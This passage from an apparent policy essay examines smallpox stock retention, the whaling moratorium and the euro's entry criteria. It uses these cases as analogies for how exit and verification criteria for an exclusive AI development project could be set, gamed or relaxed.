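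### The reviews of 2010 and 2013

The 2007 resolution led to a major review of the research, and WHO conducted another before the 2014 Assembly. Each time, the advisory committee prepared a scientific review, and a separate panel, the Advisory Group of Independent Experts, assessed the programme. The committee assembled the panel, which limited the panel's independence.

The two bodies largely agreed. Damon, Damaso and McFadden (2014) report in *Are We There Yet?* that majorities in these groups had become more supportive of ending live-virus research because of progress on tests, drugs and vaccines. The three had no reason to exaggerate this support, since they disagreed with the majorities and were arguing for more research, and Damon worked in CDC's poxvirus branch. Third World Network's *Smallpox Eradication* (2012) reports that the independent experts had already found, in the earlier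 review, no compelling public-health reason to keep the virus.

The experts agreed less about antivirals, where some work remained. A government could also accept that the approved research was nearly complete and still want to keep the virus for emergencies. But the resolutions had tied destruction to the research, and the experts' conclusions came close to meeting that condition. The Assembly set no date for destruction in 2014. Four years later most of the committee still thought live virus was necessary for antivirals, and by 2023 the committee had again listed vaccines and diagnostic tests as needing it.

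The committee's membership may have mattered, though this is hard to establish. Its members come from every WHO region, and WHO lists David Ulaeto, a scientist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, as chair. Damon joined in 2018, according to a National Academies biography. Few people know variola well without having worked with the holders, so a committee of experts will include people who value the research. This is a reason to expect the committee to lean towards keeping the stocks, even without instructions from Washington or Moscow.

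The question put to experts can have a similar effect. The National Academies' *Public Release Briefing Slides Future State of Smallpox* explain that their 2024 committee had to list ways live-virus research could help in an outbreak, and that whether to destroy or keep the virus was outside its remit. A study designed that way will find benefits, but it can't weigh them against the danger of an escape.

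### The case for keeping the virus

The holders' best argument for keeping the official stocks is that destroying them would not eliminate the virus. In June 2014 staff at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials that were labelled variola or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, and one of the strains was previously unknown. Nobody knows how many other freezers hold similar vials, or whether a government has kept a secret supply. That year, after the conflict over Ukraine had damaged what trust the two official holders had in each other, The Independent asked whether either could believe the other had destroyed everything.

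If smallpox came back, most people would have no immunity, since routine vaccination ended decades ago. Doctors would depend on drugs and vaccines that nobody can test on smallpox patients today. Related viruses are useful substitutes, but variola infects only humans in nature, and scientists still don't know why. Damon and colleagues add that drug resistance had already appeared in the laboratory, and that researchers had altered mousepox in a way that made it more resistant to the smallpox vaccine, which somebody might also do to variola.

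Research with the retained virus has also contributed to an approved drug and to safer vaccines, one of which health authorities used against mpox. WHO's inspectors have repeatedly judged the two repositories secure. A holder can reasonably say that the risk of keeping the virus there is small and known, while lacking it in an outbreak could do enormous harm. Since destruction is also hard to undo, while the next Assembly can reverse a postponement, waiting will usually look prudent, however many times governments have already waited.

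### The case for destroying it

The states and campaigners on the other side answer that any store of live virus can leak. The original agreement also supported their case. Namibia, speaking for the African proposal, said that the research was supposed to be limited in time, and asked whether its costs far outweighed its benefits. People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, delivered in 2012, complained that the number and scope of projects should have been falling towards zero after the major review but were growing.

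The campaign group Third World Network predicted early on that supporters of keeping the stocks would try hardest to create uncertainty about what was "essential" within the areas of research that the Assembly had authorised. The prediction was accurate, although not all of the reasons raised later were invented.

The evidence on drugs and vaccines also weakens the holders' case. The Institute of Medicine said in 2009 that developers could not license a smallpox drug without live variola. But the decisive studies behind tecovirimat's approval used monkeypox virus in primates and rabbitpox virus in rabbits, with variola studies as supporting evidence. The drug's value against mpox is also doubtful. Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports that it failed to shorten recovery in a large trial led from San Francisco and in a separate study in the Democratic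 Republic of the Congo. The vaccine is a better example of a benefit from smallpox research, but its active ingredient is vaccinia, a different virus.

Synthetic biology can be used to argue for keeping the virus stocks or for destroying them. If people can build variola from its published sequence, destroying the stocks removes less of the danger. But less would also be lost, because scientists could recreate the virus if they badly needed it. According to WHO's summary, the committee noted in its 2021 discussion of COVID-19 that laboratories had developed tests and vaccines quickly once they had a genetic sequence, and that one country had rebuilt the coronavirus from its sequence before reporting its first case. This could be a reason to prepare for synthetic smallpox, or to think that such preparation doesn't require keeping the stocks.

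People's Health Movement also argues that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have prevented the synthesis problem, because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. This appears to be wrong, since the 1996 resolution set a destruction date in 1999 and scientists had published complete variola genomes in the early 1990s. A weaker version of the argument holds, because the research programme has added to the information that makes synthesis easier. It sequenced many more strains, and the committee wants all the sequences made public.

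### New information or manipulation

Nothing in the public record shows that either laboratory falsified a result, and manipulation in that narrow sense explains very little of the delay. Manipulation probably explains more if the term also covers choosing the questions, setting the pace and redefining "essential", but sincere scientists do these things too.

New information does not explain the delays up to 2014 well. The main reason for keeping the virus in 1999 was the lack of a smallpox drug, but there was no drug in 1994 either, when WHO's own experts recommended destruction. Some governments seem to have become more worried about an attack or a secret stock, perhaps because of intelligence they could not publish. The research programme was indeed unfinished in 2002, but that was predictable, since three years is a short time to develop a drug. By 2011 and 2014 the new information mostly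 favoured destruction, yet the holders did not change their position. That is the best evidence that they would have wanted to keep the virus whatever the research had found.

New information explains more of the delay after 2014 than before. Neither laboratory caused the mpox epidemic, and the synthesis of horsepox did change the risk. But the Assembly treated both as reasons to keep the stocks, when each could also support destroying them or have little bearing on the decision. The holders' settled preference probably explains most of the delay before 2014 and roughly half of it since. This is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to secret stocks would attribute less of the delay to preference.

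The rule helped the countries holding the virus keep it, as they wanted. Destruction required consensus, the stocks were kept by default, and nobody had defined "essential", so the holders needed only one respectable reason every few years. They also had the virus in their own freezers, so the Assembly could not have destroyed it without their cooperation.

Checking whether a new need appeared before or after the old one was nearly met could help separate the two explanations. The evidence on antivirals tends to favor the holders, because Damon and colleagues were already asking for additional drugs and drug combinations in 2014, four years before tecovirimat's approval. An agreed list of needs from 1999 would have made this test easy to apply. A later section considers fixing criteria in advance as a remedy.

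Laboratory records would help show whether the work was deliberately scheduled to go slowly. If Vector and CDC had spare high-containment space and trained staff while the isolates waited, the slow pace would look deliberate, whereas full schedules and rejected budget requests would suggest an ordinary backlog. Reviewers without ties to either laboratory could also judge each proposed experiment without knowing that approving it would prolong retention. They would have to state whether the experiment was impossible without live variola or only better with it.

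The most direct evidence of whether the research condition guided policy would be the instructions that the American and Russian governments gave their delegations before each Assembly. If officials had settled on retention before the 2010 and 2013 reviews came out, the condition was mainly a justification. If the instructions changed with the findings and included a result that would have led the government to accept destruction, the condition was working, though slowly.

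## The whaling moratorium and the assessment that was meant to end it

The ban on commercial whaling has stayed in force even though scientists finished most of the work that was supposed to come before a reopening. In the smallpox case, by contrast, governments never agreed that the research was complete. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 in 1982, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. The California Coastal Commission (2010) reprints the wording, which required members to keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

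The moratorium banned all commercial whaling, so no member had an exclusive right to hunt or monopoly profits to protect. It therefore resembles the proposed halts to AI development more than an exclusive project. A member could also easily escape the ban by objecting within a set period. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule*, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, though Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let any member exempt itself by objecting.

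The 1990 date only required members to hold a discussion. Catch limits would stay at zero unless three quarters of the votes, the same majority that had imposed the ban, approved a different limit. Slightly more than a quarter of the voters could therefore keep the moratorium going indefinitely, whatever the scientists found.

### A formula for safe catches

According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members had two main reasons for their decision in 1982. Scientists lacked the information they needed to set catch limits by the existing method, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The exit condition reflected only the first reason.

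The Commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on a new method, the Revised Management Procedure. Its core is a formula that computes how many whales hunters may take from one stock, meaning whales of one species living in one area. Hammond and Donovan explain that the procedure explicitly accounts for scientific uncertainty, so it can work with imperfect data. The committee tested candidate formulas on simulated whale populations to check whether each would protect the whales even when catch records or population counts were wrong. In 1991, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*, the committee chose the one that a scientist named Cooke had proposed.

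According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the procedure would allow no hunting of a stock below 54% of its pre-whaling size, and its quotas would let stocks grow above 70% of that size. Every stock without a calculated limit would stay closed to whaling, and as late as 2004 the committee could provide limits for very few.

The simulations were informative because biologists understand fairly well how whale populations grow. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system becomes dangerous, so verifiers of AI safety have no simulations this good.

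### Kyoto, 1993

At its 1992 meeting in Glasgow, the Commission extended the ban for another year in a compromise that seemed to bring a resumption of whaling closer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). The following May, in Kyoto, members declined to adopt the procedure, although the Scientific Committee had unanimously recommended it. Philip Hammond, the British whale and seal expert who chaired the committee, resigned as chairman but remained a member. He told The Independent that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". In his resignation letter he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if members treated its unanimous advice on a matter of primary importance "with contempt".

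Hammond also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium. Members would still have had to debate humane killing and international observers. The majority therefore refused a step that would not by itself have allowed any whaling. They probably refused because accepting the procedure would have removed the scientific uncertainty that had justified the ban, and they would have had to defend it on other grounds.

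In The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader replying to Hammond asked whether he expected a whaling minority to dominate the Commission. The reader also doubted, reasonably, that anyone outside the committee had confirmed its simulations. By 1994, however, the committee had considered an outside review by the American fisheries service and agreed that it had dealt with every concern arising from the review.

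For the smallpox stocks, the best evidence of whether the research condition guided policy would be the instructions that governments gave their delegations. For whaling, similar evidence is public. According to Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, the minister John Gummer told MPs three days after the Kyoto meeting that keeping the moratorium had been "the prime purpose" of Britain and its allies. He named three tests that whalers would have to pass before he would discuss a resumption: healthy stocks, enforceable rules and humane killing. He said that none had yet been met.

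When one MP asked for a permanent ban, Gummer answered that the Commission existed to manage whaling, not to abolish it. He told her that arguing otherwise undermined the basis "on which we have achieved and will extend this moratorium". Britain could hardly demand that Norway respect a treaty whose purpose Britain rejected, so it had a strong reason to present its opposition as a list of unmet conditions, whatever its ministers thought about killing whales. Gummer might have accepted a resumption if whalers had passed all three tests, but his government already planned to extend the ban and had little reason to help them pass.

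### The inspection scheme

The International Whaling Commission finally accepted the procedure in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). It agreed that the specification completed "the main scientific component" of a future system for managing whaling, and that nobody should alter it without the Commission's express instruction. This was a useful protection against either side later adjusting the formula to get the answer it wanted.

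But the same resolution barred members from using the procedure until they had agreed on the rest of the system and written all of it into the treaty's binding rules. The missing parts, none of which the 1982 decision had mentioned, were an effective inspection and observation scheme, more detailed guidelines for international surveys, and a way to keep total catches within the limits.

The demand for inspection was well founded because the Commission had learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. False records would mislead scientists about a stock's history, and a safe catch limit does not protect whales if whalers secretly exceed it. The Commission asked its scientists to investigate past catch data. Members had also questioned an estimate of the number of minke whales in the north-east Atlantic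 that the Scientific Committee endorsed as the best available (Hansard, 1995). Norwegian scientists had produced the estimate, and Norway wanted to hunt those whales.

Negotiators then spent twelve years settling how many observers to send, how to track the ships, how quickly whalers should report each kill, whether to keep a DNA register of every dead whale, how to check meat on the market, and who would pay. In a 1998 resolution, the International Whaling Commission decided that the calculated limit should cover all deaths that people cause, including those from scientific whaling, fishing nets and collisions with ships. These were sensible conservation measures, but each addition gave the parties something else to disagree about.

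In 2004 the chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a complete package:

- the procedure as the scientists had agreed it;
- whaling only in national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years;
- national inspectors and observers on nearly all boats, with DNA registers;
- a fixed day on which the moratorium would lapse.

Some governments thought this was a good basis for further work. Others called the checks inadequate, and some objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the ban. The next year Japan proposed its own version, which would also have ended the moratorium. It was defeated by 29 votes to 23, with five abstentions. By 2006 the working group could not recommend any further joint effort.

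The objection to the link probably explains the failure better than any of the technical disputes. In 1994 members had agreed that the ban could not be lifted without an inspection scheme, but they had not promised to lift it once the scheme was in place. Whaling states would have had to accept observers and pay for registers without any assurance of a quota, and their opponents could keep the ban by never finishing the scheme. An exclusive AI project could easily end up in the same position if its members agreed that opening the field "requires" a verification system but not that the field opens once the system works.

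The issue of humane killing was even harder. The UK Government helped to propose minimum conditions for killing whales, including a method that reliably causes immediate insensibility or death. In the same document, it maintained that "there is no humane way to kill a whale at sea". A government can consistently oppose a practice and still want rules for it, but if the UK was right, these conditions would be an exit criterion that no whaler could ever meet.

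### Japan leaves

Governments tried again in 2010. After a support group could not reach consensus, the chair and vice-chair drafted what the International Whaling Commission (2010) called a "proposed Consensus Decision", but that year's meeting failed to agree on it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024), Japan mainly blamed the demand that it give up its Antarctic whaling.

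In 2018 members adopted the Florianópolis Declaration, which reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium. The declaration also changed the argument about ending the moratorium. When some members later proposed a programme aimed at lifting the ban, the Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC68 in Portoroz, Slovenia* (2022) urged the Commission to reject the proposal because returning to the inspection talks, and so working towards the exit condition, would defy the declaration.

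Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, complaining that the Commission had failed in its duty to promote sustainable hunting, according to doc.surf's *International Whaling Commission*, a copied encyclopedia entry. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan began commercial whaling in its own waters the next month and gave up its Southern Hemisphere hunts.

Japan still uses the Commission's formula but has changed an adjustable number in it, the "tuning level". Even an excellent formula can leave such a number for an interested party to choose. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by the government-backed scientists of Japan's RMP Team, sets the level at 0.6. The number controls roughly how large a stock should end up relative to its original size, so a lower value permits more hunting. The version that The Independent described in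 1993 aimed above 0.7. The Commission's bar on unauthorised changes could not bind Japan, a former member, and it has not constrained objectors either. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that a 2024 resolution criticised Norway and Iceland for whaling at levels "less conservative" than those the IWC accepts as sustainable.

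The harm from this has been modest. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that Japan authorised a catch of up to 412 whales this year, and that the Japanese now eat about 5,000 tons of whale meat a year, down from around 200,000 in the 1960s. A government that gave up on an AI project's exit criteria and left could do much more damage, and would have more to gain by leaving.

### Recruiting votes

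Both camps also sought to enlarge the electorate. Any country can join the IWC, even one that has never hunted whales, and each member has one vote. Gummer counted 40 countries at Kyoto. By 2007 there were 73 members, according to WWF (2007), and some of them had never had a whaling industry and had joined to defend either the whales or the whalers. WWF campaigns against whaling, so its acknowledgement that some countries joined to defend whales carries some weight. In 2024 Hungary, which has no coast, spoke for the European Union's members.

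Most of the evidence about money concerns the pro-whaling side. Antigua and Barbuda has never carried out commercial whaling but has repeatedly proposed steps towards ending the ban. When asked in 2024 about a possible exchange of favours with Japan, the country's commissioner did not deny the connection. He pointed to more than $200 million of Japanese assistance over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?", according to OceanCare's *Conservationists urge tropical island paradise Antigua and Barbuda not to push*. OceanCare opposes whaling, and aid does not prove that anyone bought a vote. A small island state might also sincerely believe that countries should be free to use marine resources.

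Recruiting new members could not realistically have lifted the ban, because that required a three-quarters majority. Japan's 2005 proposal had 29 votes against it, so it needed 87 in favour, 64 more than it received. Each additional vote against would have required three more in favour. New members mattered more for ordinary resolutions, which pass by a simple majority. In 2006 Japan and its allies passed a resolution that committed the Commission to "normalizing" its functions.

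They could also use the three-quarters rule themselves. Brazil and Argentina first proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic more than twenty years ago, and it has repeatedly fallen short of the threshold. The rule favoured whichever side wanted no change, which after 1986 was usually the side opposed to whaling.

In the latest attempt to reopen the question of commercial whaling, Antigua and Barbuda put forward a resolution on "sustainable use" at a meeting in Hobart. Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on 2 October 2026. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, counts 89 member governments at the meeting.

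### Whaling for research

While the talks dragged on, Japan killed thousands of whales under the treaty's exception for science. Article VIII lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit, and whalers may sell the meat. The Scientific Committee can comment on a proposed permit but cannot stop it, so the government that wants the whales also decides whether the research justifies killing them.

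Japan began its first Antarctic programme, JARPA, in the season after it withdrew its objection to the moratorium. Its stated aim was to help resolve the disagreement about the ban by estimating the size of the minke stock. Over 18 years JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Japan started a larger successor, JARPA II, in November 2005, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. One of JARPA II's objectives was to improve the management procedure for Antarctic minke whales, although the Commission had accepted a completed procedure eleven years earlier.

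Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in 2010. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) summarises the judgment and contains a striking comparison of plans and results:

| Species | Planned annual sample | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 103 in 2012–13 |
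| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan never revised its objectives or targets to fit these catches, and maintained that the much smaller numbers could still give meaningful results. The judges took this as a sign that the targets had been larger than the science needed. They found little analysis behind the sample sizes, and no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Even by Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback whale samples were too small to provide the information the programme needed. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. JARPA II also had no end date, so, like the smallpox programme, it could extend its own mandate.

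The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. The ruling is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest, because the judges accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly be called science, and that killing whales for data was not unreasonable in itself. They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the procedure for submitting its plans.

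The judges' method would suit an AI verifier. They asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given Japan's stated aims, without trying to define science or discover what Japanese officials really wanted. If the members of an exclusive AI project said they needed five more years of safety research, a reviewer could ask the same question by comparing the planned experiments with those the project had run, and its publications with its budget.

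Enforcement was weaker. The order covered only JARPA II, and in 2015 Japan announced a new Antarctic programme. The next year members voted 34 to 17, as the South China Morning Post reported, to set up a working group to help assess such programmes, but they still could not refuse a permit.

### Whether the added conditions were legitimate

The anti-whaling states have a good reply to the charge that they unfairly changed the criteria for ending the moratorium. A review based on science alone would have been a defective exit test, because it assumed that whalers would report honestly and obey the limits. The Soviet deception showed that this assumption was false, and governments that find a flaw in their test should fix it. The anti-whaling states also had grounds for insisting that whalers give up research permits before any resumption, since a catch limit means little if each government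 can grant itself more whales. The judgment against Japan later showed how far a government could stretch the exception for research.

The ethical condition also has a factual basis. Icelandic authorities have found that harpooned whales sometimes take up to two hours to die. Whether the treaty allows such concerns to decide the matter depends on how one reads it. In his dissent from the 2014 judgment, Judge Owada described one view that the treaty's meaning should follow changes in society since 1946, and an opposing view, which he traced to the treaty's original basis, that it remains an agreement about managing a resource. The treaty's stated purpose includes "the orderly development of the whaling industry", which favours the second view, though most of today's members prefer the first.

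Compliance was a legitimate condition to add, but it should not have been left open-ended, with no date, no agreed standard for adequate inspection and no promise about what would follow. Opposition to whaling on principle was a legitimate reason to vote for a ban, but not a condition that evidence about whale numbers or inspection could ever meet. Members who held that view in 1982 supported a text that referred only to science, perhaps because an openly permanent ban would not have won three quarters of the votes. Britain has since become more direct. In Defra's October 2026 statement, *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, the government calls on the remaining whaling countries to stop and sets no conditions under which they might resume.

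## The euro's numerical entry criteria

The whaling commission's members agreed on a formula for safe catches but never used it to set catch limits. The governments that planned the euro relied much more on numbers. Their 1992 Maastricht Treaty set numerical conditions that a country had to meet before adopting the currency.

The euro's entry criteria let countries join one at a time, whereas meeting an exit criterion would open a whole field. Existing members gained little from keeping others out, and a country outside the euro could still run its own currency. The closest AI equivalent is a staged exit, in which an exclusive project admits states or developers as each passes a test.

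### The criteria and the inflation formula

The European Central Bank (ECB) manages the currency and reports on applicants alongside the European Commission, the EU's executive. The ECB's *Convergence Report 2004* (2004) sets out the treaty's tests:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inflation | At most 1.5 percentage points above that of, "at most, the three best performing Member States" |
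| Government deficit | At most 3% of GDP, unless it has fallen substantially and come close, or the excess is small, exceptional and temporary |
| Government debt | At most 60% of GDP, unless it is "sufficiently diminishing" towards that level |
| Long-term interest rate | At most 2 points above the rate in the same best performers |
| Exchange rate | Two years in the EU's exchange-rate mechanism without severe tensions |

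A country meets the deficit and debt criteria unless the EU's finance ministers have formally decided, by vote, that it has an excessive deficit. A political body therefore helps verify compliance, even though the criteria are numerical.

The inflation limit depends on other countries' inflation rates. *2006 Convergence Report on Lithuania* (Albers, Plecity and Zakova, 2006) calculates it for the year to March 2006, when the three lowest rates were 0.9% in Sweden, 1.0% in Finland and 1.5% in Poland. These average 1.13%, and adding 1.5 percentage points gives 2.63%, which the Commission rounds to 2.6%.

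This limit (the "reference value") fell as low as 1.8% in July 1999 and reached 3.3% in early 2002. A country with 2.7% inflation would have met it in the Commission's 1998 and 2002 reports but not in its 2000 and 2004 reports. An AI test that required newcomers to match the three safest developers would also change over time, and incumbents could make it harder by improving their own scores.

### One-off measures

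The first applicants were judged on their 1997 budgets. In December 1996 the EU's leaders stressed that government finances must be sustainable and "not affected by measures of temporary effect", according to the *Monthly Report* (1998) of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Two of the largest applicants still relied on such measures.

Italy levied a "euro tax" in 1997, worth roughly 0.6% of GDP, and promised to refund part of it. It later refunded about 60%. France took 37.5 billion francs, a little under 0.5% of GDP, from France Télécom, the state telephone company, and in return assumed the cost of its employees' pensions. The payment reduced the deficit for one year, but the pensions would add to government spending for decades.

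Italy reported a deficit of 2.7% for 1997, down from 6.7% a year earlier, and France reported exactly 3.0%, according to European Sources Online. Without the two measures, the deficits would have been about 3.3% in Italy and 3.5% in France. Italy might still have qualified, because the treaty allowed a deficit above 3% if it had fallen substantially and come close to 3%, but other governments would have had to agree that 3.3% was close.

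Both measures were public and consistent with the accounting rules. They fit the causal form of Goodhart's law because neither left the government's finances permanently stronger. But they explain only a small part of Italy's four-point improvement. According to the European Commission, the average EU deficit fell from 6.1% of GDP in 1993 to 2.4% in 1997, more than one-off receipts on this scale could have produced.

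In *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (2004), the OECD economists Koen and van den Noord argue that accounting conventions leave room for judgement, which governments may exploit when fiscal rules threaten to bind. Their statistical analysis in the published version confirms that gimmicks become more likely as deficit rules tighten, and finds a weaker effect for debt limits. Countries with more centralised budgeting seem less prone to them. Koen and van den Noord expect to have seen only "the tip of the iceberg", since they excluded undisclosed tricks and small measures. Their slides quote a retired statistician who recalled that, despite overwhelming technical arguments for the solution proposed in one accounting decision, "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it".

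### The debt of Belgium and Italy

In 1998 the Commission recommended that eleven countries adopt the euro. Eight of them had debts above the limit of 60% of GDP. Some, such as Germany (61.3%), Portugal (62.0%) and Spain (68.3%), were fairly close to it, but Italy had 121.6% and Belgium 122.2%. The Independent's *They're in* judged that both countries could take decades to reach an acceptable level, and that keeping them out for that long was politically impossible.

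The clause allowing debt that was "sufficiently diminishing" made their admission possible, since the treaty did not say how fast debt had to fall. Italy's debt ratio was only slightly lower in 1997 than in 1996. According to European Voice, some finance ministers asked Italy to reach 60% of GDP within ten years of the start of monetary union. That meant cutting the ratio by more than six percentage points every year, and it was still above 100% a decade later.

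The European Monetary Institute, the ECB's forerunner, criticised both countries over their debt. The Independent reported that Germany's government and central bank also asked them for firmer commitments, but did not make further debt reduction a condition of entry. The Commission was also flexible about the exchange-rate criterion. Italy and Finland had spent less than two years in the exchange-rate mechanism, but the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, argued that the actual stability of their currencies mattered more, according to The Independent.

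These decisions can reasonably be defended. Excluding two of the EU's founding members until perhaps 2030 would have punished them severely for debts that earlier governments had run up, and both countries now had deficits below 3%. But the wording could have excused almost any country whose debt was falling, so in practice the ministers decided how much the 60% limit mattered.

This episode fits Goodhart's law only loosely, because the governments that applied the test relaxed the cut-off and nobody distorted the debt figures. The adversarial form of the law comes closest, since those governments had aims of their own. An exclusive AI project could likewise relax its exit criteria for a powerful applicant if those criteria relied on words such as "satisfactory" and its members did not want to refuse.

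### Greece's deficits

Greece did not qualify in 1998. It asked for a new assessment in March 2000, and in June ministers decided that it met the conditions for adopting the euro in January 2001. In 2004 a new Greek government audited the public finances, and Eurostat (2004), the EU's statistical office, then published revised deficits:

| Year | Reported deficit, % of GDP | Revised deficit, % of GDP |
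|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The 1999 figure matters most because it covers the last full year before the decision. Two corrections account for nearly all of the change. Greece had left out military purchases worth 0.86% of GDP. It had also wrongly recorded payments worth 0.73% of GDP to state-owned companies as share purchases, which do not add to the deficit. Together the corrections pushed the deficit above 3%, though neither would have done so alone.

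The 1999 result is a little less certain than the table suggests. Eurostat wanted to count military equipment when suppliers delivered it, but Greece said it had no delivery data, so the revision counts the equipment when Greece paid for it. If deliveries in 1999 had justified a correction of only 0.4 points, the revised deficit would have been just under 3%. The figures for 1997 and 1998 would still have been far too high.

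The revision also weakened Greece's case on debt. In the reported figures, the debt ratio fell from 108.2% in 1997 to 105.2% in 1999, and at that pace it would have reached 60% in about 30 years. In the revised figures it fell from 114.0% to 112.3%, and reaching 60% would have taken about 60 years. Ministers might have accepted the slower pace too, given how they treated Belgium and Italy.

The new government had an interest in showing that its predecessor had hidden a deficit. But Eurostat had doubted the Greek figures for years, attaching reservations to them several times and forcing Greece to reclassify several items in 2002. The International Monetary Fund also had higher figures than Greece had given Eurostat for debts that the state had taken over from other bodies.

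Some of the errors may not have been deliberate. Joaquín Almunia, the commissioner for economic affairs, blamed both understatement by the Greek authorities and mistakes in estimation (*Introductory remarks to press conference on 2004 Convergence Report*, 2004). To the extent that officials understated the deficit on purpose, this was the simplest adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because an applicant misreported its own score.

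Greece kept the euro, and DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004) reported that Commission officials did not consider its membership in question. If an AI verifier discovered false safety data after opening the field to other developers, it would have even less chance of reversing its decision, because those developers would already have the knowledge.

People often confuse the misreported deficits with Greece's later currency swaps. In December 2000 and June 2001, Greece agreed with Goldman Sachs to exchange some of its foreign-currency debt for euros at artificial rates. This reduced the reported debt, but Greece had to pay the bank the difference later, so the deal worked much like a loan. Goldman Sachs later said that the deal had cut Greece's debt by about €2.4 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP, and had complied with the rules of the time.

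The ministers had approved Greece's entry in June 2000, so the swaps cannot have helped it qualify. They were meant to improve its figures once it had been approved. Like the euro tax, they belong under the causal form, because they lowered the measured debt without lowering what Greece would eventually pay. If an exit test checked a developer only once, on entry, the developer could do something similar afterwards.

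### Lithuania and the tenth of a point

Lithuania applied to adopt the euro in March 2006, with a deficit of 0.5% of GDP and debt below 19%. On 16 May the Commission found that it met every economic criterion except inflation, which averaged 2.7% against a limit of 2.6%. European Sources Online's *Commission snubs Lithuania’s euro bid* put the unrounded gap at 0.07 percentage points.

Lithuania complained that the treaty did not specify how to calculate the limit. It was right about the text, which refers to the inflation rate of "at most" three best performers without mentioning an average. The published rates give different results under different readings:

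| Reading | Limit, March 2006 | Lithuania, at 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three lowest rates in the EU (the method used) | 2.6% | Fails |
| The lowest rate alone, Sweden's | 2.4% | Fails |
| The third-lowest rate, Poland's | 3.0% | Passes |
| Average of the three lowest rates among euro countries | At least 2.8% | Passes |

The last row follows from the ranking. Of the three countries counted, only Finland used the euro. Poland had the third-lowest inflation in the EU, at about 1.5%, so any euro country that replaced Sweden or Poland must have had a rate at least that high. Lithuania therefore failed a test for joining the euro because two countries outside the euro had low inflation.

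The Commission had also varied its choice of countries before. In the year to August 2004, Lithuania's prices fell by 0.2% on average, the lowest rate in the EU. Including Lithuania would have made the limit 1.9%. The Commission left it out and set the limit at 2.4%. Almunia explained that countries with falling prices could not count as "best performers". The ECB left Lithuania out too, calling it an "outlier", and said it had no mechanical rule for such exclusions.

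A month later, Lithuania's average had risen enough for the Commission to include it in the calculation, and the limit dropped to 1.9%, according to the monthly series that Albers and colleagues compiled. This half-point drop was about seven times the gap that kept Lithuania out of the euro in 2006. It made little difference in 2004, because none of the eleven countries under review had spent the required two years in the exchange-rate mechanism. The problem resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because low inflation stops being a sign of stable prices once prices start to fall.

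Besides the 0.07 points, the case for refusing Lithuania rests on the treaty's requirement that price stability be sustainable. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2006 on Lithuania* (2006) forecast average inflation of 3.5% for that year because of rising wages and energy prices. The ECB's *Rapport sur la convergence* (2006) gave similar reasons. Lithuanian households still paid only about half the euro area's average price for gas, bank lending was growing fast, and employers were running short of workers. The EU's own rules caused some of the expected inflation, since raising tobacco taxes to European levels would add two points in total by 2010.

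The Commission could also point out that it had calculated the limit the same way in earlier reports. Changing the method during an application would have encouraged every later applicant to propose a formula that favoured it. The Commission had also correctly forecast that Lithuania's inflation would rise, and it reached about 11% in 2008. Lithuania did not adopt the euro until 2015.

The published number is harder to defend as the reason for the refusal. Agence Europe's *Vilnius said to be respecting inflation criterion* (2006) reports that two days later, Lithuania announced that it met the criterion on the April data, which had raised the limit to 2.7%. A gap that can disappear in a month is weak evidence of whether a country's prices are stable. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which chance and measurement error affect who passes.

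The forecast was the better argument for refusing Lithuania, but it required judgement, and the same institutions had used their judgement generously in 1998. Part of the difference comes from the texts, because the debt criterion allows for improvement and the inflation criterion does not. Political weight probably mattered too, as refusing Lithuania did far less harm to the existing members than refusing Italy would have.

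### Powers to check the figures

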